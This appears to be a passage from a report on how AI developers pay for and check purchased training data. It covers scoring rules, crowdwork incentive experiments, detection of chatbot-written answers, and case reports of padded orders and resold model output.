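Suppose one seller's two answers are 100 and 300 words long and another seller's are 200 and 400. The shares of the first seller's answers that are at most 100, 200, 300 and 400 words long are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the second seller's are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The squared differences add up to 0.5, and multiplying by 2 × 2/4² gives 0.125. If the first seller instead submits two chatbot answers of 900 words each, the result is 0.3125. A rule that pays more for low results would pay more for the real answers.

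Paying sellers on this statistic alone can fail, because adding fake data sometimes lowers it. Clinton and colleagues simulated yes-or-no data in which a seller could add coin flips, or random answers with the same share of yeses as its real data. They tried three standard comparisons, including the original Cramér–von Mises statistic, and each rewarded at least one of these tricks.

Their own rule turns the comparison into a prediction. To score a seller, the buyer picks one item at random from the other sellers' data. It then uses the seller's data to predict what share of the others' remaining items are no larger than that item. The seller's loss is the squared error of the prediction, and a larger loss means less pay. The buyer makes the best prediction it can assuming the seller's data is real, so fake data can only make the prediction worse on average. If everyone else is honest, each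 seller does best by being honest too.

Sellers also do better by supplying more real data, unless an extra item would add no information. For data that varies continuously, an honest seller's average loss is at most (1/6)(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of items it submits and m is the number of items the buyer compares them with. If m is 10,000, this limit is about 0.0017 for 100 submitted items and about 0.0002 for 1,000.

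The best prediction requires a statistical model of what the data might look like, which is hard to specify for text or images. Clinton and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that predicts directly from the shares in the seller's data, after mixing in some of the other sellers' items. Lying can then help a seller a little, but with 25,000 items on each side of the comparison, it can't reduce the average loss by more than 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For text, a small language model turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and the method compares the sellers on each number and averages the results.

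They tested this version on questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. The dishonest seller used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write fake questions based on the seller's real ones, and submitted equal numbers of each. Cheating raised the seller's average loss from 0.0003 to 0.0011 with 500 real questions, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 with 2,500. In a similar test with 1,000 flower photographs and fakes from a small image generator, cheating raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032. The standard comparisons also detected the fakes in these tests, but they come with no proof that a seller can't profit by lying.

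These results are encouraging, but the fakes came from weak models. A current model would probably write more convincing questions, and a seller could generate several versions and submit the ones that most resemble real data. The proof covers clever fakes too, but it only guarantees that faking doesn't pay on average, and a fake that matches real data on all 768 numbers might cost the seller very little. The method also assumes that all sellers draw from the same source. If one lawyer writes about tax and the rest write about leases, the tax lawyer's data will look suspicious even if it is excellent.

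The rule is also weak against widespread cheating, because it makes honesty the best choice only when the other sellers are honest. Suppose the others all use the same chatbot and submit answers of 9 hundred words. In the word-count example, an honest seller whose answers are 1 and 3 hundred words long now gets a bad result of 0.3125, while one who uses the chatbot gets a perfect 0. This could happen without a conspiracy, since many sellers might independently choose the same popular model. A developer could protect against this by comparing every seller with data it collected itself, much as it might use gold questions (tasks with known answers) to check workers. But it would have to collect enough trusted data to make the comparison meaningful, and it hoped to avoid that expense.

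### Paying for measured improvement

A developer could ignore what the data looks like and pay for its effect on a model. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, does this with a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let v(T) be a model's test performance after training on a collection of datasets T. The value of dataset i is

φᵢ = average of v(T with i) − v(T)

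where the average is over every order in which the datasets could join the training set, and T contains whatever joined before i.

For example, suppose datasets A and B each improve a model by 60 points when used alone, but by only 100 points together because they partly overlap. A adds 60 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 50. B's value is also 50. The values always add up to the total improvement, which makes them convenient for dividing a budget.

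Calculating the values exactly takes far too much computation for large models. Twenty datasets can form more than a million combinations, and each combination requires its own training run. Developers can estimate the values by adding datasets in randomly chosen orders, but 100 orders of 20 datasets could still take 2,000 runs. Data Banzhaf, which Wang and Jia proposed in 2023, gives every combination equal weight so that randomness in training distorts the values less, but it still depends on comparing many combinations.

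Sellers can also cheat by copying their own data. If A's owner submits a second copy of A under another name, the copy adds nothing to the model, but B now joins first in a third of the orders instead of half. B's value falls to 46.7, and A's owner gets 53.3 for the two copies. With ten copies, the owner gets 58.2. A buyer can easily remove exact copies, but a seller could have a chatbot reword them.

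An ablation test, which compares models trained with and without one dataset, takes less computation but fails in the opposite way. With two copies of A, removing either one makes no difference, so both appear worthless. If the second copy was stolen, the honest owner gets nothing. Both methods also depend on the developer's performance test, and a seller who knows what is on the test can write data that helps with little else.

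Researchers have tried cheaper ways to measure contributions. *D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype marketplace in which sellers keep their data and train a copy of the buyer's model themselves, so the buyer can't take the data without paying. The system learns which sellers' updates are most useful and asks those sellers more often. It then adopts the update closest to the average, to exclude malicious ones. Computer operators get 30% of the buyer's payment, and sellers share the rest according to their measured contributions.

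With between 50 and 200 sellers, D2M reached 98.75% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits and 56.5% on a harder set of photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 3% when up to 30% of the computers running the system were malicious, but that is little evidence of how well D2M handles bad data. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the update closest to the average can fail by itself. For example, it may pick a poor update if ten sellers have poor data and three have good data. D2M is supposed to prevent this by asking the most useful sellers first. Both image datasets are also tiny by the standards of a leading AI developer.

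### Grades and marketplace scores

*Minding the Data Quality Gap*, an opinion piece by a former hedge fund employee, compares AI training data to American wheat before 1857, when the Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades. Until then, farmers' crops went into shared grain elevators, where good wheat was mixed with diseased grain and dirt. With grades, buyers no longer had to inspect every load, and trade expanded.

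The piece suggests grading data by "epiplexity", a measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed for how much learnable structure a dataset contains. To estimate it, a buyer trains a small model on the data and plots the model's error during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final error. Random noise scores low because the model never learns to predict it, and so does endless repetition, because the model learns it at once. Rich material such as well-structured code scores high. In a test on chess games, changing the order of the information made the data harder to learn from and raised its epiplexity. Models trained on the reordered data did better on tasks that required understanding the board.

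This might help a developer reject repetitive padding without reading it all. The experiments used models of up to 160 million parameters, which can train on a single graphics processor. But the measure doesn't distinguish true patterns from false ones. If a chatbot applies the same mistaken legal rule in thousands of contract reviews, that rule is also structure a model can learn.

Grading works less well for data than for wheat. Bushels of the same grade are interchangeable, but a second copy of a good legal rubric is worth little to a developer that already has the first. A task's value also falls as models improve, so its grade would go out of date. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) likewise argues that data resists standardization. The large companies also may not want grades. According to *Minding the Data Quality Gap*, developers keep their methods of judging data secret for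 competitive reasons, and vendors prefer to present their products as unique because comparison would push down prices. The paper suggests that a neutral company whose business depends on trustworthy measurement would be better placed to set standards.

Some marketplaces already have their own quality scores. LabelSets advertises more than 140 datasets on Product Hunt's *Labelsets* page, each with a quality score and a free sample of 1,000 rows. The score covers accuracy, consistency, coverage, freshness, balance, format and how densely the data is labelled. None of these measures shows who or what made the data, and the first question from a reader was how buyers could be sure the data was collected with permission.

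The automatic checks in Bright Data's *data validation for customers* are more modest. One requires a certain percentage of values to be unique, so that a list of companies, for example, doesn't include the same LinkedIn address twice. This helps catch accidental duplicates, but rewording an item is enough to get past it. Opendatabay, another marketplace, advertises "due diligence scoring" and provenance checks in its entry in a directory of IBM partners, but IBM notes that it generally doesn't validate what companies write there.

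These are sellers' descriptions of their own products, and none includes evidence that higher-scoring data trains better models. Such evidence is also missing from the newer trade in failed companies' records. No company has released tests comparing training on real companies' records with the alternatives, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on training environments, says varied and detailed Slack conversations from one firm can be more valuable than all the messages, emails and calendars of another, which suggests that grading by type of record would not work well. Buyers are still spending heavily. In August 2026 Google outbid Mercor for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, paying $10 million for a collection that included 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages,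 or less than two cents a message.

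## Experiments on data workers: pay, effort and use of AI

Payment rules improve data only if the people who make it respond to money roughly as the theory assumes. Researchers have tested this mainly on crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small sums. Paying them more per task sometimes doesn't improve quality, and bonuses for good work help only on some tasks. Crowd workers can also now paste in a chatbot's answer, which many of the usual checks miss.

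### When more pay buys better work

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where companies and researchers post small paid tasks. Workers put traffic photographs in chronological order or searched for words in puzzles. Those on higher rates did more work, but it was no more accurate. They also thought the work deserved more money, so they were no more motivated than workers on lower rates. The method of payment mattered more. Paying for each finished puzzle got better work for less money than paying for each word found.

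Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, for a base payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra $1 regardless of how they performed. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got only the base payment. Including the base payment, the conditional bonus cost $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 for the guaranteed bonus.

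Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional dollar makes MTurk workers more careful because they see all pay as partly conditional. A customer can reject bad work, which costs the worker the payment and damages their approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised some workers the base payment for finding a single mistake. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the promise.

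Ho and colleagues turn this into a simple model, in which a worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks careless work has an 80% chance of being accepted and careful work is certain to be, and that being careful takes 20 cents' worth of effort. At a base payment of $0.50, being careful earns the worker only 10 cents more on average, so it isn't worth the effort. At $1.50, it earns 30 cents more, so it is worth the effort. But a worker who expects the customer to accept everything gains nothing from being careful at any rate of pay.

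This could explain why Mason and Watts got a different result. Their workers received extra instructions, which may have left less doubt about what they had to do to get paid. The explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues didn't rerun the earlier experiments to test it. Workers' beliefs also matter for spot checks, because workers are deterred by how likely they think they are to get caught, not by the actual likelihood. A vendor whose contractors suspect that nobody reads their rubrics may get careless work even if it checks often.

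The bonus also has to be large enough to notice. In a further proofreading experiment, a bonus of $0.05 made little difference, and each extra dollar was associated with workers finding about 1.4 more mistakes. The exact target mattered less, and asking workers to find 25% of the mistakes worked about as well as asking for 75%. Asking for all of them didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

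Ho and colleagues tried four tasks in all, and a $1 bonus for quality helped on only two of them.

| Task | Workers | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
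| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No clear effect; accuracy was already 95% |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No clear effect; accuracy was 75% |

A bonus seems to help when extra effort can improve the result, but it won't help people understand an accent they can't make out. This is only a correlation across four tasks, but vendors can cheaply check whether a bonus is likely to help by running a small pilot at fixed pay and seeing whether people who take longer do better work. Writing a rubric is probably like proofreading, since another hour of thought may turn up a missing criterion. Rating medical advice without medical training is probably more like trying to understand an accent, so a vendor would do better to hire a doctor than to offer a bonus.

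### How many crowd workers use chatbots

All these pay experiments predate ChatGPT. In June 2023, about six months after its release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that MTurk workers were using language models for 33 to 46% of the summaries in a small test. They paid 44 workers $1 a summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They then trained a small model to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. It classified 99% of test examples correctly. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 of those (33% of the total) a probability of at least 98%.

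Keystroke records supported the estimate. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the model classed all five as human. Another 13 contained pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, and the model classed 10 of them as AI-written. Still, 46 summaries is a tiny sample, and the error range on the lower estimate alone is 20 to 45%. Summarizing is also easy for chatbots.

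The team repeated the task that July on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated AI use at 33 to 35% among 168 workers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tried to deter AI use among another 720 workers. With no deterrent, the estimated rate was 28%. It fell to 16% when they told workers not to use AI and made copying harder, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Only asking workers to write the summary in their own words had little effect.

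The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords from the abstract than the human ones did (40% compared with 31%), but they were also much more alike (46% compared with 27% on a measure of similarity). A buyer who graded each summary separately would therefore prefer the AI-written ones and might not notice the loss of variety. When workers had been told not to use AI, even the summaries that looked human kept fewer keywords.

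More recent measurements differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave about 50 people on each platform a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They looked for people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or one person was using several accounts.

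The Prolific figure is consistent with a larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which analysed keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These figures don't show that AI use on Prolific has fallen since 2023. The earlier estimates came from a task that suits chatbots and were based on the wording of the answers. The later ones came from surveys and behavioural studies and were based mostly on pasting and keystrokes, so they would probably miss a worker who retyped a chatbot's answer.

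People also use AI for some tasks and not others. Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect their chances of future work. Nearly a third said they had used it for some of their survey answers, according to Stanford's business school. That is compatible with 8% using it on any one survey.

Software that completes whole surveys by itself seems much rarer. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify this result because Prolific hasn't let them use its detection tool. The study also didn't cover people who paste in a chatbot's answers, which is the more relevant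 problem for data vendors.

### What happens to the AI-written answers

Workers suspected of using AI sometimes give better answers than other workers and sometimes worse. In the keystroke study, the people who apparently hadn't typed their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had read the text, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answer that question easily, so perhaps the suspected users used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

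Preventing AI use doesn't necessarily fix carelessness. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for another 51 people on MTurk, at least 27% still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. They detected no AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had politely asked not to use it. Rules seem to work best on people who are already fairly conscientious.

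Some AI-written text gets into datasets even when researchers notice it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen ones that looked AI-written. Most of the 44 removed at least some of these answers, but six people reported leaving them in without any label. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this very survey.)

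The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor clue, though, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance.

These rates are hard to apply to expert data, and neither 8% nor 84% is a sensible guess for doctors and lawyers. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for five minutes' work, so a chatbot could save each person only a few minutes. A doctor who spends ten hours on a rubric could save most of a day by using one, but could also lose a well-paid job if the vendor found out. Experts paid by the hour also have less reason to rush.

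### Gold questions

A vendor can mix gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into the work and pay a bonus to workers who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine cases. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

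Liu and colleagues chose gold questions using a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They picked two cases where its predictions were most certain. These look like ordinary questions, so workers can't easily save their effort for them. Half of the participants got the cases unchanged, and the other half got them with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, as in many surveys.

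People who got both hidden gold questions right scored 92% on the other seven questions, and people who missed at least one scored 81%. When the gold questions were obvious, the scores were 90% and 83%. The hidden questions separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each group the difference may be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn it. Two gold questions are too few for real use, since someone guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

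They also prove that lengthening the test only slowly reduces the role of luck in who gets the bonus, because workers adapt. The more precisely a test measures effort, the more safely a worker can aim just above the pass mark. With n gold questions, the variance in who gets the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If workers' effort stayed fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

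Chatbots are a bigger problem for this method because it selects questions that an AI model already answers with near certainty. A worker who pastes every question into a good chatbot will probably pass. These gold questions catch people who click at random. To catch chatbot users, a vendor would need questions that experts reliably get right and chatbots get wrong, and would have to keep replacing them as models improve.

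### Scoring workers by agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, a buyer can compare workers' answers with one another. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, an earlier MTurk experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw, found that workers did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This scheme and a penalty for disagreement each raised the average of 2.08 correct answers by almost half an answer, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). But workers will also agree with one another if they all copy from the same chatbot.

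Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to give credit only for agreement that a chatbot can't explain. For a task such as labelling comments as toxic or harmless, the method works like this:

1. Several workers label each comment, and the buyer has a language model label it too.
2. The buyer groups the comments by the model's label, so that all those it called harmless are together.
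3. Within a group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker about the same comment. The worker loses a point if their label matches the other worker's label for a different comment in that group.
4. The buyer averages the results over many comparisons, giving each group a weight that matches its share of the comments.

Suppose two careful workers each label as toxic 20% of the comments that the model labeled harmless, and they agree on 90% of the comments in this group. When the buyer compares their labels for different comments, the labels match 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. The score is the difference between these two rates, so each worker scores 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. A worker who copies the model labels every comment in the group harmless. Those labels match a careful worker's 80% of the time, whether or not the comments are the same, so the copier scores zero.

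Real chatbots don't give identical answers every time, so copying can still earn a little credit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models and two existing datasets, one of toxicity labels and one of preferences between chatbot answers. When the buyer used the same model as the cheaters, people's labels still agreed more closely with one another than with the chatbot's. If the buyer doesn't know which model the cheaters used, they suggest trying several and keeping each worker's lowest score.

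They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The results are reported as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The method averaged between 0.85 and 0.94 on the four labelling tasks. On the preference ratings, which are closest to what AI developers buy, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the same method without the model's answers.

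With an AUC of 0.85, a cheater still outscores a real worker in about 15% of pairs, so a low score is a better reason to check someone's work than to dismiss them. The accuracy is also uncertain, because the cheaters were simulated and some of the "real" workers may have been careless. The mathematical guarantee for practical use covers only simple cheating, such as copying on some questions and working honestly on the rest, but not people who blend their own answer with the chatbot's. The method also assumes that human judgement is the standard, so if the chatbot is usually right and people share a misconception, it may reward the misconception.

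Rubrics would be much harder to score in this way than labels. At least two experts would each have to write a rubric for the same question, which would double the cost, and two good doctors might choose quite different criteria. Zhang and colleagues sketch a version for written text, in which GPT-4 turns each piece into 19 numbers for comparison, but they describe it as a preliminary step.

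## Case reports: padded orders, AI-written expert work and resold model output

Most of the evidence about AI use and padding in expert data comes from journalists, who rely on leaked documents and people in the trade, many of them unnamed. They have reported AI-written or worthless work on projects for Google and OpenAI. They have also reported that in China, middlemen took most of the budget for some orders, and some vendors sell the output of other companies' models.

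### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with people who knew the relevant subjects. Internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine describe a flood of spam from contributors between March 2023 and April 2024. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's summary of Inc.'s report for the news site Futurism, quotes their description of it: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

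Former workers told Inc. how this happened. Clients asked for people with certain degrees, but a former manager who approved contributors' work said nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team, which had too few people to track them down. Many spammers got paid anyway. Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would also have excluded any honest experts there. Supervisors were told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognize AI-written text.

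Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." Scale was disputing that the spam reached Google, but didn't deny that contributors submitted it. The leaked documents, as Landymore describes them, don't settle whether it reached Google. Even safeguards that work fairly well can let some spam through. In a hypothetical case where 30% of submissions were spam and reviewers removed nine-tenths of it, about 4% of the delivery would still be spam. Landymore wonders whether bad data explains the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but this is a guess.

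Other reports make the basic account more believable. Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some labelled workers as low quality or cheating, and others listed people Scale had banned by mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including one on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. When somebody buys an account, the vendor may be paying a person it never vetted.

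Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, hired Scale to identify items in images. Robert Sun, a founding engineer at Dexterity, said the labels seemed almost AI-generated, according to The Information's *The Startups Taking on Scale AI*. Dexterity moved to a smaller supplier after a couple of years. Sun's impression of the labels' quality doesn't show that a model made them.

Google stopped working with Scale too, but only after Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of the company in 2025. A developer has good reason to avoid a supplier half-owned by a rival, whatever the quality of its data, so we can infer little about spam from Google's departure. The timing still weakens the theory that reputation keeps vendors honest, because Inc. published its documents after Meta had invested and more than a year after the events they describe.

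### OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various projects. For Project Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rated the replies, partly on whether the chatbot was too flattering. According to one document, projects could include more than ten thousand contractors.

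Two of the three contractors said people had been dismissed for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." A former contractor, who had not enjoyed the job and wanted "a little boost," admitted using AI. The contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

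Some of this work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The article names the recruiter Crossing Hurdles as one of the firms that found people for Project Lily. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. Outsource Accelerator's *AI human trainers weigh high pay against job risk*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, puts Mercor's pay at $150 an hour for poets and $250 for dermatologists. Mercor monitors billable hours with time-tracking software, partly to stop contractors from using AI.

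Dismissal can be a serious penalty at these rates. Someone who works 20 hours a week at $50 an hour would lose $1,450 in about a week and a half without work, which is the penalty needed in the earlier spot-check example. People who use AI anyway may expect not to be caught, or may think the project will end soon.

Contractors also do the checking. According to the documents, reviewers should look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. They may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use GPTZero or any other detection program, because such programs "are not reliable". Scale had told supervisors to use such a program for Bulba Experts.

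Human reviewers can also misjudge whether work is AI-written. They post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but reviewers post only the examples they already suspect, and they may never learn whether they were right. A worker could unfairly lose a job for working fast and using dashes.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes experts once it confirms they have done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the extract in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). Mercor's answer supports the main claim, because a company that had never removed anyone for this would be unlikely to describe how it does so. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence that experts use AI on these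 projects and that vendors catch some of them.

It is much weaker evidence of how many contractors use AI. Suppose "tons" meant 200 people caught in a project of 10,000. Then about 2% of contractors used AI if reviewers caught nearly all of them, but 20% did if reviewers caught only one in ten. More dismissals could mean more cheating or better checks.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose between chatbot answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. Searching for AI-style writing would not detect such ratings, although gold questions might.

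### The 100,000-item order

The most detailed account of padding is in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, which credits it to the technology outlet 硅星人. A leading model developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan (about $7) each, or 5 million yuan in all. The order then passed through several firms, and each took a share of the money.

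| Who | Received per item | Passed on | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan | 30 yuan | 20 yuan |
| Subcontractor in a regional data park | 30 yuan | 12–15 yuan | 15–18 yuan |
| Campus agents and group-chat organizers | 12–15 yuan | 1.5–3 yuan | 9–13.5 yuan |
| Student | 1.5–3 yuan | nothing | 1.5–3 yuan |

The students, who attended low-ranked colleges, were offered 3 to 6% of what the developer paid. A student who spent ten minutes on each medical question would earn 9 to 18 yuan an hour, or about $1.30 to $2.60. Few people would take the time to check a drug interaction at that rate. Paying the main contractor more wouldn't help much, because if every firm kept the same proportion, doubling the price to 100 yuan a question would add at most 3 yuan to the student's pay for each one.

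According to Z Finance, developers usually spot-check 3 to 5% of such orders. The contractors therefore polished the first 5% of the items and used a script to pad the rest.

A random check by competent inspectors would have exposed the padding. If the developer had picked 3,000 items (3%) at random from the whole delivery, about 2,850 of them would have been padding. Even in a random sample of ten, the chance that every item came from the polished 5% is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

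Even poor inspectors should have noticed the padding. If they recognized only one padded item in ten, they would still have found about 285 in the sample of 3,000. If they recognized only one in a hundred, they would have found about 29, which could pass for ordinary carelessness, since honest work with a 1% error rate has about 30 mistakes in a sample that size.

If the story is true, either the contractors could predict which items the developer would check, or the inspectors could hardly tell padding from expert work. The detail about the *first* 5% suggests that inspectors started at the top of the file. The developer could easily fix that by drawing a random sample after the whole order has arrived. If the inspectors couldn't recognize bad legal advice, the developer would have to hire lawyers, which would cost more.

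The developer may also not have checked the data very carefully. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that rich companies had approved large data budgets at the start of the year, and that buying more data surely wouldn't make results worse. Z Finance also repeats a report from 硅星人 that some vendors privately promise shares or a cut of the income to people who influence purchases. These claims have no named source, but they would explain weak checks better than a shortage of statisticians would.

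The account names neither the developer nor any contractor, so no firm has answered it. Why the contractors needed students if a script wrote 95% of the items is also unclear. Perhaps the students wrote the polished part, or the story combines several orders. Datong, one of the cities it mentions, does have a large labelling industry. The government chose it in 2024 as one of seven national data-labelling bases, according to 传智教育's *大同市数据产业人才培养实施方案* (2025), a training company's proposal to the city. This makes the setting plausible but doesn't confirm the order.

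### Robot data sold several times

Subcontracting causes similar trouble in the robot data trade. In *数采商眼里的具身智能*, an article for the business magazine Caijing, 黄 (2026) profiles a trader under the pseudonym Lao Tai. His firm manages more than a thousand people in small Chinese cities. Some wear cameras while they tidy, carry or clean things, and developers use the recordings to train robots.

Lao Tai told 黄 that video from a single camera sold for more than 200 yuan an hour a year ago and now sells for just over 100. Raw footage sells for 15 to 20 yuan an hour, and footage of unknown origin for as little as 3 to 5 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026). Lao Tai points out that this is less than the wages of the person wearing the camera. A seller charging so little has probably copied the footage from somebody else's order. Contracts usually forbid resale, but people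 at several stages can keep a copy, and he says someone else can sell a recording five times for every time you sell it.

A very low price is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the data is bad. A copied video of someone folding shirts is as useful for training a robot as the original. However, a developer may already own the same video, and the people who paid to make it get nothing from the resale, which leaves them less money for careful work. Some robot makers now use software to check whether a recording matches data they already have before they buy it.

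Some orders don't seem to require any data. Robot companies preparing to go public asked Lao Tai to trade with them so that both sides could report more revenue. In one deal worth several million yuan, one party agreed to buy hardware and the other to buy data, and neither delivered anything. A vendor with such customers has no commercial reason to keep up quality. Lao Tai is a single pseudonymous source, but he admits taking part in a deal that makes him look bad, which gives his account some credibility.

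### Selling another model's reasoning

Some vendors sell a model's reasoning traces and don't pretend to employ experts. According to Z Finance, many Chinese data companies run large numbers of problems through leading foreign models or strong open ones and save the traces. They tidy the format, have a person check a few, and sell the result as advanced reasoning data. Some of them quickly earned revenues of tens of millions of yuan this way, and some earned more than 100 million (about $15 million). Z Finance doesn't name any of these companies.

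The margins could be very high. At the earlier list price of $15 per million tokens, a 20,000-token trace costs $0.30 to generate, so a package of 100,000 costs $30,000. If the vendor charged 50 yuan per trace, the per-item price in the Beijing order, it would take in about $730,000, 96% of it gross profit. This is only an illustration, because Z Finance gives no actual prices for traces.

A developer that can generate the same package for $30,000 has little reason to pay $730,000. Chinese developers clearly know how, since Z Finance reports that many of them spent the past two years training their own models on the output of stronger ones. Synthetic data has "largely won" over human writing for examples of how to follow instructions, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training. People in the industry told Z Finance that developers will soon drop vendors who only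 pass on traces.

The business may survive a little longer because foreign AI companies are making it harder to collect their models' output in bulk, which makes a vendor's access valuable. Outside vendors also put some distance between a developer and legally doubtful material, the purchasing manager said. A developer that buys for this reason may prefer not to know exactly where the data came from, and so won't reward a vendor for keeping good records.

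Buyers may not get traces from the model they paid for. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about relay sites, which resell access to AI models. Some secretly provide a weaker model than the one they advertise, and some keep users' data and sell it to developers for training, according to 老编聊科技's *这门"躺赚"的生意，要凉了？* (2026). A vendor that collected its traces through such a site could unknowingly sell a weaker model's output under the advertised model's name.

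### Jinyan Su on small vendors

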